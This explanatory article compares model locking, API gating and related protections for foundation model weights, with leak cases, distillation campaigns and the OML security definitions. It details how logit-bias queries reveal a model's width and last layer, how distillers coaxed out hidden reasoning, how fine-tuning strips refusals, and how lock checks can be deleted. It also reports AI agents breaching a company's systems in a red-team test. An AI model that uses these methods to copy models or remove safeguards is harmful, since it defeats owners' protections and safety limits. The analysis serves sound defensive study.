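# Model locking compared with API gating, watermarking and fingerprinting for foundation models

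## What leaks when a model's weights leak

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large neural network that a developer trains once on a very large body of text or images and that many people then use for many purposes. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the weights. The model consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the plan for combining those numbers with an input, and anyone who has both can run it. Training may take months and a great deal of money, but copying the file takes about as long as any other large download.

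Owners have four main ways of guarding a model. With API gating, the owner keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users only send queries and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). With model locking, the owner alters the weights so that the model performs well only for someone who supplies a secret key. Output watermarking puts a hidden statistical signal in the model's text or images that a detector can find later. Fingerprinting lets the owner recognise a copy or descendant of the model by a natural or planted trait. How much each method helps depends on what the person it guards against already has.

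### The file and what its holder can do with it

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, write a neural network as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of weights. A present-day language model has billions of weights. To train the network, the developer runs it on an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this until the error stops falling much. A saved copy of θ is called a checkpoint.

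Inference is the use of the finished model, with θ held fixed. A language model takes in the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. All of this runs on whatever machine holds the file, without involving the owner or sending a message to anyone, so the owner may never learn that a copy is in use. The file is not especially large. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to four bits, known as quantisation, usually lowers quality a little but shrinks the file to about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick.

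The holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset. The procedure is the same as in the original training, but θ starts from the owner's trained values, so it needs little data and computing. People use it to teach a model a new subject or style, and also to remove behaviour that the owner put in, such as refusing dangerous requests. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of another. It doesn't require the other model's weights, but someone who has them can generate outputs without limit and see the full set of probabilities behind each one. In March 2023 a Stanford team combined the two techniques to make a model called Alpaca, fine-tuning the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written, for less than $600 in all.

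A user with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and read outputs, while a user with white-box access can read, run and change the weights. *OML* (Cheng, Contente et al., 2024) describes the difference as one of control. Behind an API, the owner can filter inputs, modify outputs or replace the model without asking, and the user cannot verify any of it. When the weights are released, the user gains privacy and independence, but the owner can no longer enforce safety limits or collect payment.

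The same paper gives a small example of why white-box access is so hard to defend against. Suppose the owner ships the model inside a program that returns nothing without a valid digital signature from the owner. Even if the signature scheme is unbreakable, the attacker can open the program, find the branch that checks the signature, and delete it to recover the original model.

Special hardware has a related limit. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading its contents, and large cloud companies increasingly run models inside TEEs. Wang and colleagues point out that a TEE secures the place where the model runs but does not protect a working copy once it is outside. Anyone with that copy can keep running it, resell it or build it into another product at full quality.

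Deleting a leaked model from its host does little to contain it either. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, describes a members-only site that keeps model files available through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another without a central server. Members earn credit at four times the normal rate for sharing a model when only one copy remains. On 30 November 2026 the public catalogue listed 33 items, totalling about 936 gigabytes, and 23 of them were models that someone had altered to remove refusals. The file sizes and checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) of all 33 matched the originals on Hugging Face, the main public host for model files. These are openly published models, and the originals were still online at the start of December, so the site has not yet had to replace a deleted original. But the method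 would work just as well for a stolen file, because members would still have exact copies if a host took the original page down.

### Leaks and intrusions, 2022 to 2026

On 6 October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and AI-drawn pictures. Its source code and image models were soon circulating on BitTorrent. NovelAI had made its image model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, so hobbyists already had free software that could run the leaked version with little extra work. The company could announce the breach and secure its repositories, but it couldn't disable the copies, and hobbyists later blended the leaked weights into their own models.

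Meta lost control of LLaMA about a week after announcing it. On 24 February 2023 the company offered the language model in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March a 4chan user posted a BitTorrent link to the files. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. Such requests can remove pages and discourage companies from building products on the model, but they can't delete copies on private disks. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

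In the third case, an anonymous account uploaded a language model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face in late January 2024, under the name "miqu" and in quantised form only. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from the French developer Mistral. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model, trained starting from Llama 2. Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked but did not describe the watermark in that post. The watermark may be how Mistral knew where the file had come from. Identifying the source did not undo the leak, and Mistral did not force the page's removal. Mensch left a comment there suggesting that the uploader might consider attribution.

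Intruders reached model weights again in October 2026, this time at Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), Fireworks discovered a first breach on 6 October. On 24 October the attackers used a break-in at an outside cloud provider to get into the company's development machines, and from there to more customer data. Fireworks published a fuller account on 9 November (Greig, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a report from Taiwan, says the intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) says this access was limited to a small number of customers and describes the weights as unfinished.

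The two reports do not make clear whether "incomplete" and "unfinished" refer to a checkpoint from the middle of training or a file with some of the weights missing. A checkpoint would be a working model, though weaker than the final one, whereas a file with missing weights may be useless. The intruders may not have been after the weights, since both reports connect the attack with "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to hosted models and resell it. Fireworks has replaced credentials, isolated the affected systems and notified the customers concerned. As in the earlier cases, these steps do not recover or disable anything the intruders copied.

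Two other incidents that month involved frontier developers, but no one has found that weights were accessed in either. On 9 October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the charge concerns intercepting conversations, not taking files. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) carries OpenAI's statement that "at this time" it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is the company's own finding, and the FBI was still investigating when OpenAI gave the statement.

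Later in October, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives both companies' accounts. Cathedral's draft report lists pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages, some of them about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirms access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems but says the agents never reached model weights, source code or customer conversations. The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing, but apparently not about the weights, which are absent from Cathedral's list as Chowdhary reports it.

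### Four kinds of taker

The people in these stories did not all have the same things, and a protection that stops one of them may be irrelevant to another.

Someone who downloaded LLaMA from the BitTorrent link needed only the file to use the model, because Meta had not locked it. Wang and colleagues ask what such an outsider could do with a locked model. They assume a fairly capable attacker, who can read and alter every weight, knows the architecture, and may fine-tune the model, distil it, prune it (delete weights that seem to matter little) or attach small trainable additions called adapters. The attacker lacks the key and has only a limited amount of the kind of data the owner used to train the model. That limit on data may be realistic for a hobbyist, but much less so for a company or government that can collect or buy what it needs.

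"Key" also has a looser meaning here than in cryptography. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the key is a set of positions in θ and the original values of the weights at those positions. The owner sets those weights to zero to lock the model and restores them to unlock it. In other schemes, the key is a special input or a transformation that stays inside a piece of hardware.

An insider, such as an engineer, may have both the locked model and its key. They can unlock the model once and pass on the unlocked version, which others can then use without the key. Wang and colleagues set this case aside. They assume that trusted hardware stores the key and releases it properly, and they do not consider attacks that extract keys from that hardware. This is a reasonable way to divide up the problem, but it means that good results against outsiders are not evidence of protection against insiders.

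Licensed customers and device owners have the file because the model's owner gave it to them. A hospital may want to run a diagnostic model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building, and a phone maker may build a model into the handset. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy, quick responses and less network traffic as the attractions of running models this way. But the model then sits on a machine that someone else controls. Developers usually isolate it, either in software or in a TEE, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that numerous studies have found ways around such isolation. Their review covers 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers deal with attacks on intellectual property, such as model theft, so owners' worries about copying seem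 to have shaped the research on defences more than the research on attacks.

Unlike an outsider, a customer also has a working model to learn from. Cheng and colleagues account for this in their definition of security, where the attacker has full white-box access to the protected model and can also ask the owner to authorise N queries. The attacker then has N inputs, each with its valid permission and the correct answer, and can use them to train a substitute or to look for a way of forging permissions. A customer can also leak the model to outsiders. The miqu leak began with one employee of one licensed customer, and after the upload anyone with enough disk space could have the file.

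A rival that has an account but not the weights can send queries, save the answers and distil its own model from them. Developers have accused competitors of doing this on a large scale. The resulting model has different weights, and it may come close to the original on the kinds of question the rival asked but fall well short on others. Every query also passes through the owner's servers, where the owner can log it, refuse it or close the account.

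## Keeping the model behind an API

In API gating, the owner of a model f(x; θ) keeps all copies of the weights θ on machines it controls and releases only outputs. The user sends an input x with a credential, usually a long secret string called an API key. The server looks up the key's account and decides whether to accept the request. If it accepts, it computes f(x; θ) and returns some or all of the result.

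The owner can put any software around the model, including software for billing, filtering and logging. But an owner that sells access through partners may not have full control, because it may have to rely on their security as well as its own. For example, customers can reach Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

An owner can also withdraw or change a gated model long after launch, which isn't possible with a file that people have already downloaded. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes how the company restricted what API accounts could do with a model's record of its reasoning. On several Claude models, the restriction applied to accounts created from 31 August 2026 onward, and on two later models it applied to every account. The change required no update from customers, so those affected could not keep the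 old behaviour by declining one.

### What a rival can learn from the answers

The owner of a model behind an API has to give paying customers its answers, and a rival can train on them. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of getting access through resellers and using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers.

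| Developer | Disclosure and period | Exchanges | What the campaign sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies on political topics |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | September (May to July) | over 151 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
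| Moonshot | September (May to July) | over 23 million | reasoning, and answers to pass on to its own customers |
| DeepSeek | September (14 days in July) | over 12.1 million | reasoning, and answers to pass on to its own customers |
| Zhipu | September (17 days in June and July) | over 3.4 million | reasoning, grading, help with training |
| Xiaomi | September (20 days in March and April) | over 400,000 | new answers to its customers' old conversations |

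At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported a smaller figure in June. The two counts may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The September report has no totals for the other two developers it names. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers who had logged other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company. A rival can therefore collect a model's answers without opening an account.

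All these counts and attributions come from Anthropic, and the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, reports them as allegations. Anthropic describes its evidence in some detail, including matching internet addresses, shared payment methods, request data that pointed to particular staff members, and sightings of the same actors by other companies. But outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the claims because it also used the campaigns in its February statement to argue for export controls on chips. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a rival's model improved. Some of Moonshot's requests, for instance, were allegedly live questions from its own customers, which it passed to Claude while telling them they were using its Kimi model.

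Most of the later campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps are good training material because the student model learns how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Owners have responded by hiding them. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that Anthropic tested how much hiding helps. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries instead. The student trained on summaries was still a capable programmer, but working out how much of that ability came from Claude would require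 the student's score before any of this training.

Hiding the reasoning is hard because the model needs it again later in the conversation. Anthropic's API gives the customer an encrypted block that the customer can't read but sends back with the next message, so that Claude can read it and continue. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these blocks and got Claude to write out the reasoning in plain text in new sessions. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

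The August restriction responded to this. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. On some models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it. If Anthropic bans the account, a distiller's thousands of stored blocks should then become useless. A ban does not affect plain-text answers the distiller has already saved.

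Early results look good for the owner. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to 许, Anthropic also reported drawbacks. It turned away paying traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. Its filters wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, but since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake.

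Distillers blocked by one model can also switch to another. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which Zhipu's staff thought was less well protected. Once a rival has the answers, the owner's remaining options are mostly legal and political, and these have been slow. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that Anthropic asked lawmakers to penalise the Chinese companies, and that the US government was due to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June but did not do so.

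### How answers once revealed part of the weights

Distillation copies what a model does but produces different weights. In 2024 two groups showed that an API could also expose some of the original weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

The method depends on the shape of a language model. For each prompt p, most of the network computes a list of h numbers, g(p), where h is called the hidden dimension or width. The last layer, the projection matrix W, turns these into one score (a logit) for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary:

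z = W · g(p)

A final step converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary size l is much larger than the width h. In the smallest LLaMA model, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096, so the matrix W has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns.

Suppose an attacker sends n different prompts and sets the resulting score lists side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden lists g(p). Each column of Q has 32,000 entries but is a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of W, so at most 4,096 columns of Q can be linearly independent, however many prompts the attacker sends. The rank of Q is therefore at most h, and with more than h random prompts it will almost always equal h. The attacker keeps sending prompts until the rank stops rising, and the rank at that point is the width.

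Real outputs contain rounding errors, so the attacker computes the singular values of Q, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the drop came at almost exactly 2,048, the model's width. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and estimated the width to within one dimension on five. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of the official 768, and concluded that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

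The same calculation gives the layer itself, up to an unknown h × h matrix G, so the attacker gets W · G instead of W. The attacker cannot tell from any set of answers which of the two the model uses, because the rest of the network could compensate for G and produce the same scores.

Commercial APIs did not return all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the few likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias of up to 100 to the scores of tokens they chose. That was enough. If an attacker adds a large bias b to token i, the token rises into the visible list, and its original score relative to the favourite token v follows by subtraction:

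z_i − z_v = log p′_i − log p′_v − b

Here p′ denotes the probabilities after the bias is applied. With five visible tokens, each request gives the scores of four new ones. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same leak independently and calculated that getting the scores for a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 requests. Finding only the width takes fewer requests, because the attacker needs the scores of just over h tokens per prompt. For gpt-3.5-turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, Carlini and colleagues found the width for under $200 and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width at about 4,096.

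These methods did not recover enough of a model for an attacker to run it. In the smallest LLaMA model, W accounts for about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or about 2 percent. Earlier methods that extract whole networks work on small ones of a simpler design, and Carlini and colleagues give several reasons, including size, why they don't work on commercial language models. The new methods did reveal a model's width, which is a good clue to its total size, a design detail OpenAI had chosen not to publish. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

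### A stolen key and a stolen file

The owner could respond to both kinds of leak because both went through its servers. Copying the file is another matter, and there is a short argument that gating is then worth nothing:

1. A gate can act only on requests that reach the owner's servers.
2. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model on other machines, and so never has to send a request.
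3. The identity checks, filters, prices and logs are separate programs on the servers. Copying the weights does not copy them.

If these premises are true, the gate doesn't limit how a leaked copy is used. The second needs a small qualification, because the thief must have suitable hardware. The largest models need a server with many specialised chips, which rules out most hobbyists but not companies or governments. As for the third, developers train some protections, such as refusals of dangerous requests, into the weights themselves, so these remain in a leaked copy. But they aren't part of the gate, and fine-tuning can remove them. The gate also protects the owner's later, improved models, so a leaked copy goes out of date, but it stays as useful as it was when it leaked.

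Resellers of Claude often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, according to Anthropic. A thief can send requests at the victim's expense until someone notices and the owner cancels the key. After that, the thief loses access to the model and keeps only the answers already received. In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) propose training a model served by API to answer only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, so that a stolen key alone would not be enough.

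Cancelling an API key always ends that key's access, but thieves can get more keys. Anthropic found one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when the company banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. 许 reports that Anthropic has since banned some accounts within two hours of their first attack. Owners can get better at limiting how much a distiller takes before each ban, but they have no way to cancel access to a stolen checkpoint.

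### Guarding the file

Gating depends on the security of the machines that hold the weights. In May 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. Level 3 extends to organised cybercriminals and insiders, level 4 to the ordinary operations of leading state hacking programmes, and level 5 to those states' highest-priority operations. RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and thought developers would need government help to reach the highest level.

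Some developers have since made commitments along these lines. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale and recommends higher security levels as models acquire more dangerous abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard aimed at criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. The standard requires, for example, that two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic does not promise that the standard will stop sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically, and those attackers may have the most to gain from a leading model's weights. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral's agents got into the company's business systems but did not reach the weights, which is some evidence that it keeps the two separate.

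Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, because answers are tiny compared with the model. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a group of servers that sends out a million answers a day sends about 3 gigabytes. If the owner caps outgoing traffic near that amount, a thief who used the entire allowance would need about 47 days to remove a 140-gigabyte model, and customers would get no answers during that time. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take almost two years. Anthropic included early limits of this kind in its 2025 standard. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI blocks outside connections from its internal systems unless staff have approved them.

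Limits on outgoing data are less effective for a service with hundreds of millions of users, because its total traffic could hide a large file. The owner has to set limits for each group of servers and watch for a thief who spreads the file across many of them. Quantising the model to four bits would also cut the thief's 47 days to about 12. The limits don't prevent someone from carrying a copy of the model out of the building on a disk.

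### What users give up

Users of a gated model give up some of the benefits of having their own copy, starting with privacy. Each request gives the model's owner a readable copy of the user's text, and the user may not know who else receives it. Anthropic describes material from requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek had allegedly forwarded to Claude without telling their customers. It included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, working passwords for a Russian government database, and a Chinese technology company's internal plans. These customers had trusted one company with their data, but a second, foreign company read it and later described it publicly.

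Users also depend on the owner's decisions. Cheng and colleagues point out that customers can fine-tune a closed model only as far as the API permits. Anthropic's August restriction was aimed at distillation, but it may also cause errors for developers who have nothing to do with distillation, if their programs shorten a long conversation, insert reminders into it or switch tools partway through. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common of these practices. As a stopgap, developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning, but the model then works without it and may produce much more text, which the developer pays for.

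Users also cannot inspect the model or be sure which one is answering, as Anthropic's report showed in the case of Moonshot's customers. Finlayson and colleagues saw the leak they had found as a partial remedy. The space of scores that a model can produce differs between models and shifts when the owner changes the weights, so it works as a signature. A customer could use it to identify the model behind an API or notice an unannounced update, so they suggested that providers might prefer to leave the leak open. The check needs the same detailed probabilities as the attack on the last layer, so a provider that withholds them to protect its weights also prevents the check.

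## What a lock is and what it can guarantee

Model locking is an attempt to build controls into the model file itself, because an API's controls don't apply to copied weights. People have used words like "lock" and "key" for quite different protections, some of which do nothing once an attacker has the file.

### Locking, unlocking and the key

Wang and colleagues, whose key is a list of withheld weights and their positions, define a lock by that key and two operations. If θ* stands for the trained weights and S for the chosen positions, the key is

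κ = {(i, θ*_i) : i ∈ S}

The locking map Φ sets the weights in S to zero, which gives the locked weights θ_ℓ = Φ(θ*, κ). The unlocking map Ψ reverses this, so Ψ(θ_ℓ, κ) = θ*.

The key must meet three conditions. It must be compact, with far fewer positions in S than in the whole model. Without the key, the model's error on the owner's data must be at least M, a threshold high enough to make the model unusable. With the key, the error must be at most a small number ε₀. A compact key can still be much larger than an encryption key, which is typically 32 bytes. Wang and colleagues withhold 5 percent of the neurons by default, and 5 percent of a model with 70 billion weights would be 3.5 billion numbers, or 7 gigabytes at two bytes each.

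These conditions leave out most of what an attacker would do. The condition on error without the key applies to θ_ℓ as the owner shipped it, not after an attacker fine-tunes it. The attacker also doesn't need the original values, because a network usually works about equally well with many different settings of its weights. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they explain why an owner can update a model by changing only the key, since they count any weights close enough to a fully fine-tuned model as a success. They also cite an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network could take a supercomputer millions of years. That estimate is less reassuring because ordinary training may find values other than θ* that work. The positions of the zeroed weights are also easy to find, because trained weights are rarely exactly zero.

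### Permission for each input

A key of this kind unlocks the whole model at once. A user who can then read the unlocked weights has an ordinary model that the owner can't lock again. Cheng and colleagues propose OML (for "open-access, monetizable, loyal") to give finer control. Anyone may download an OML model, but they need separate permission for each input.

The user computes h(x), a short code tied to the input x, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it uses its secret key k to compute a permission p_x = σ(h(x), k) and sends that back. The user then runs the protected model M_oml on the pair (x, p_x), on their own machine. Cheng and colleagues compare the result with the original model M in three ways, where Δ is a distance between two outputs and T is the cost of a computation:

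- **Loss with valid permission:** Δ(M_oml(x, p_x), M(x)) ≤ ε_utility
- **Degradation without it:** Δ(M_oml(x, p), M(x)) > ε_robust for any invalid p, where ε_robust is larger than ε_utility
- **Overhead:** T(M_oml) ≤ (1 + ε_overhead) · T(M)

With an ε_overhead of 0.2, for example, an answer that used to take 10 seconds takes at most 12.

If h is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the input without revealing it, the owner can bill for each question without reading it. This restores some of the privacy that users lose with an API, but it also limits what the owner can enforce. Cheng and colleagues want OML to block harmful uses before the model computes anything. An owner who sees only h(x) can refuse a customer but can't tell whether a question is harmful. To block only harmful questions, the owner would have to see x or get some proof about its contents.

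The measure of degradation is also flawed, at least for language models, because it records how far an output is from the original model's output rather than how bad it is. Two good answers to the same question may share hardly any words.

### Four cases that test the definition

Suppose an owner encrypts the weight file with a standard cipher. This is an excellent lock by Wang and colleagues' conditions, because the key is tiny, the encrypted file is useless as a model, and decryption restores every weight exactly. While the file is on a disk, encryption is also safer than withholding 5 percent of the weights, which would let a thief read the other 95 percent. But an ordinary program has to decrypt the weights into memory before it can run the network, and someone who controls the machine can copy θ* from there and run it anywhere.

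Restoring withheld weights also puts θ* into memory, so this kind of lock needs a safe place for unlocking just as much as encryption does. Its practical advantages are that the locked part can stay in ordinary storage and that an owner who changes only the weights in the key can send customers a new key instead of a new model. Encryption is better for protecting a file in storage or in transit. The two terms are worth keeping separate because encryption hides the file, while a locked model still runs without the key but performs badly.

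The signature-checking program described earlier is a harder case for the definition. In Cheng and colleagues' notation it is

M_oml(x, p) = M(x) if Verify(h(x), p) is true, and no output otherwise.

This wrapper scores almost perfectly on their three measures. An authorised user gets exactly the original output, anyone else gets nothing, and checking a signature takes very little compute compared with running a large model. But an attacker can defeat it by deleting one branch of the program, so a lock can score well on all three measures and provide no security. In slides on the same work, Cheng and colleagues say an attacker can remove the check, tamper with its result, or counterfeit a permission. A strong signature scheme prevents only counterfeiting.

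A password in a system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of the user's messages, is weaker still. The prompt might instruct the model to refuse anyone who doesn't give the password. This may stop casual users behind an API, but someone who has the weights can change or remove the system prompt. The owner never changed the weights, so θ_ℓ is identical to θ*. In *Identity Lock*, Su and colleagues train a model to answer only when given a secret phrase, which changes the weights and so can count as a lock.

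The withheld adapter is a borderline case. A hospital might fine-tune a public language model to assign billing codes, keep the changes in a private adapter, and release everything else. The adapter is a compact key. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common design uses two thin matrices that together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in the original. Adding the adapter restores full performance. Without it, users still have a capable general model, which may assign billing codes badly but do everything else well. Wang and colleagues measure error on a particular dataset, so the same file can be locked for one task and open for others. The hospital has protected only the difference between its model and the public one, which may be small if the public model is already decent at assigning billing codes.

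### Why the check has to be part of the computation

The wrapper fails because its check contributes a single bit, and the attacker already knows what that bit should be. Cheng and colleagues address this with what they call verifier entanglement, in which the owner builds the check so deeply into the network that removing it would ruin what the network has learned.

Simple versions don't achieve this. The slides suggest altering the network's activation function, the small non-linear step between layers. A common one, ReLU, computes max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. When a permission check fails, the protected model would compute max(x, 1) instead, and the errors would build up from layer to layer. But an attacker who knows the architecture knows the number should be 0 and can change it back everywhere. Scattering the check over hundreds of places makes this more tedious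 but not much harder.

The owner can do better by leaving out something the computation needs and the attacker can't guess. Cheng and colleagues describe the essence of OML in roughly these terms: the owner keeps a small "critical" part of the computation, and users run the rest themselves. A smaller secret part takes less computation to run in a protected place, but it is a simpler function, so an attacker who sees its inputs and outputs needs fewer examples to learn a replacement. If the missing part is the same for every input, as withheld weights are, a single leak unlocks the model permanently.

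When a network is trained to check permissions itself, nobody can easily read the network and cut the check out. But according to the slides, such training is difficult with digital signatures, because a nearly correct signature earns no partial credit and gradient-based training therefore has no gradient to follow. A network can learn to check a smoother kind of permission, but an attacker who has collected valid examples may then learn to produce it too.

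The owner can also try to hide the check. Software obfuscation renames variables, adds fake branches and tangles the order of operations to make a program hard to read. It barely slows the model down, but Cheng and colleagues don't think it offers any guarantee, and they expect a dedicated team to break it eventually. Language models may shorten the time that takes. Elastic (2026), a search and security software company, tested obfuscation against Claude Opus 4.6 in April and reported that language models can undo some kinds in a reasonable time, which shifts the advantage to the attacker. It expects makers of obfuscation tools to respond. With a neural network, the attacker may not even need to understand the program. If the weights are in memory while the model answers an authorised query, the attacker can save the memory and look for very large blocks of numbers.

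### Two games for the attacker

Cheng and colleagues add two security games because the three measures can't distinguish a wrapper from a real lock. In both games, the attacker is the customer described earlier, who has white-box access and up to N authorised queries.

In the extraction game, the attacker must produce a stand-alone model M′ that needs no permission. The referee then draws a new input x* from the normal distribution of inputs, and the attacker wins if M′ is close enough to the original on it:

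Δ(M′(x*), M(x*)) ≤ ε_utility

In the forgery game, the attacker sees a new input x* and must produce a permission p*. The attacker wins if the protected model then gives a good answer:

Δ(M_oml(x*, p*), M(x*)) ≤ ε_utility

A scheme is secure for running time t and N queries if no attacker within those limits wins with more than a stated small probability. The wrapper loses the extraction game because deleting the check gives M′ = M. The forgery game's winning condition is sensible because it depends on the model's answer rather than on the permission. A meaningless string that happens to make the model work therefore counts as a forgery.

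The extraction game is easier for the owner to win than it may seem. Cheng and colleagues set ε_utility to 0 for their cryptographic constructions, so the attacker wins only if M′ matches M exactly. A rival that distils a model 95 percent as good would usually lose this game, because the model's probabilities would differ slightly from the original's, but would still take the owner's customers. A more useful test would let the attacker win once M′ is good enough to hurt the owner.

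The stated probability of winning also needs a baseline. On a yes-or-no task, an attacker who guesses wins about half the time. If the owner built M from a public model, the attacker can submit that public model unchanged and win on every input where the two agree. No lock can reduce the probability below this baseline, because the attacker can reach it without using the locked file.

### What the theorems prove

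Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can get permission to query every one and store the answers in a table that replaces the model. If the number is infinite, the attacker can fit a model of the right type to random examples, and its error shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

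The theorem rules out only absolute guarantees. Nobody will build that table for a language model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token prompts. Any realistic claim about a lock has to state how much computing power the attacker has and how many answers they can get from the model.

The second theorem is more encouraging and relies on indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a mathematically defined form of obfuscation. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) gives the usual two conditions. First, the obfuscated program must compute exactly what the original did. Second, if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient procedure can distinguish their obfuscated versions with more than negligible advantage.

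Researchers settled for this after finding that they couldn't achieve something stronger. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026), the first of three explanatory posts by a co-founder of Ethereum, describes the ideal as a program that reveals no more than an API to it would. A downloaded model would then be as safe as one kept on a server. But a 2001 result showed that no method can do this for all programs. Having the code always reveals something more, if only because one can run the program on its own code.

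Cheng and colleagues start with the wrapper circuit C(x, p), which returns M(x) when the signature is valid and noise when it isn't, and publish its obfuscated version, iO(C). Obfuscation doesn't change the circuit's output, so an attacker who gets a good answer on a new input must have forged a valid signature. This conclusion holds if the signature scheme is unforgeable, if the attacker can't find two inputs with the same h(x), and if the noise isn't accidentally close to the right answer.

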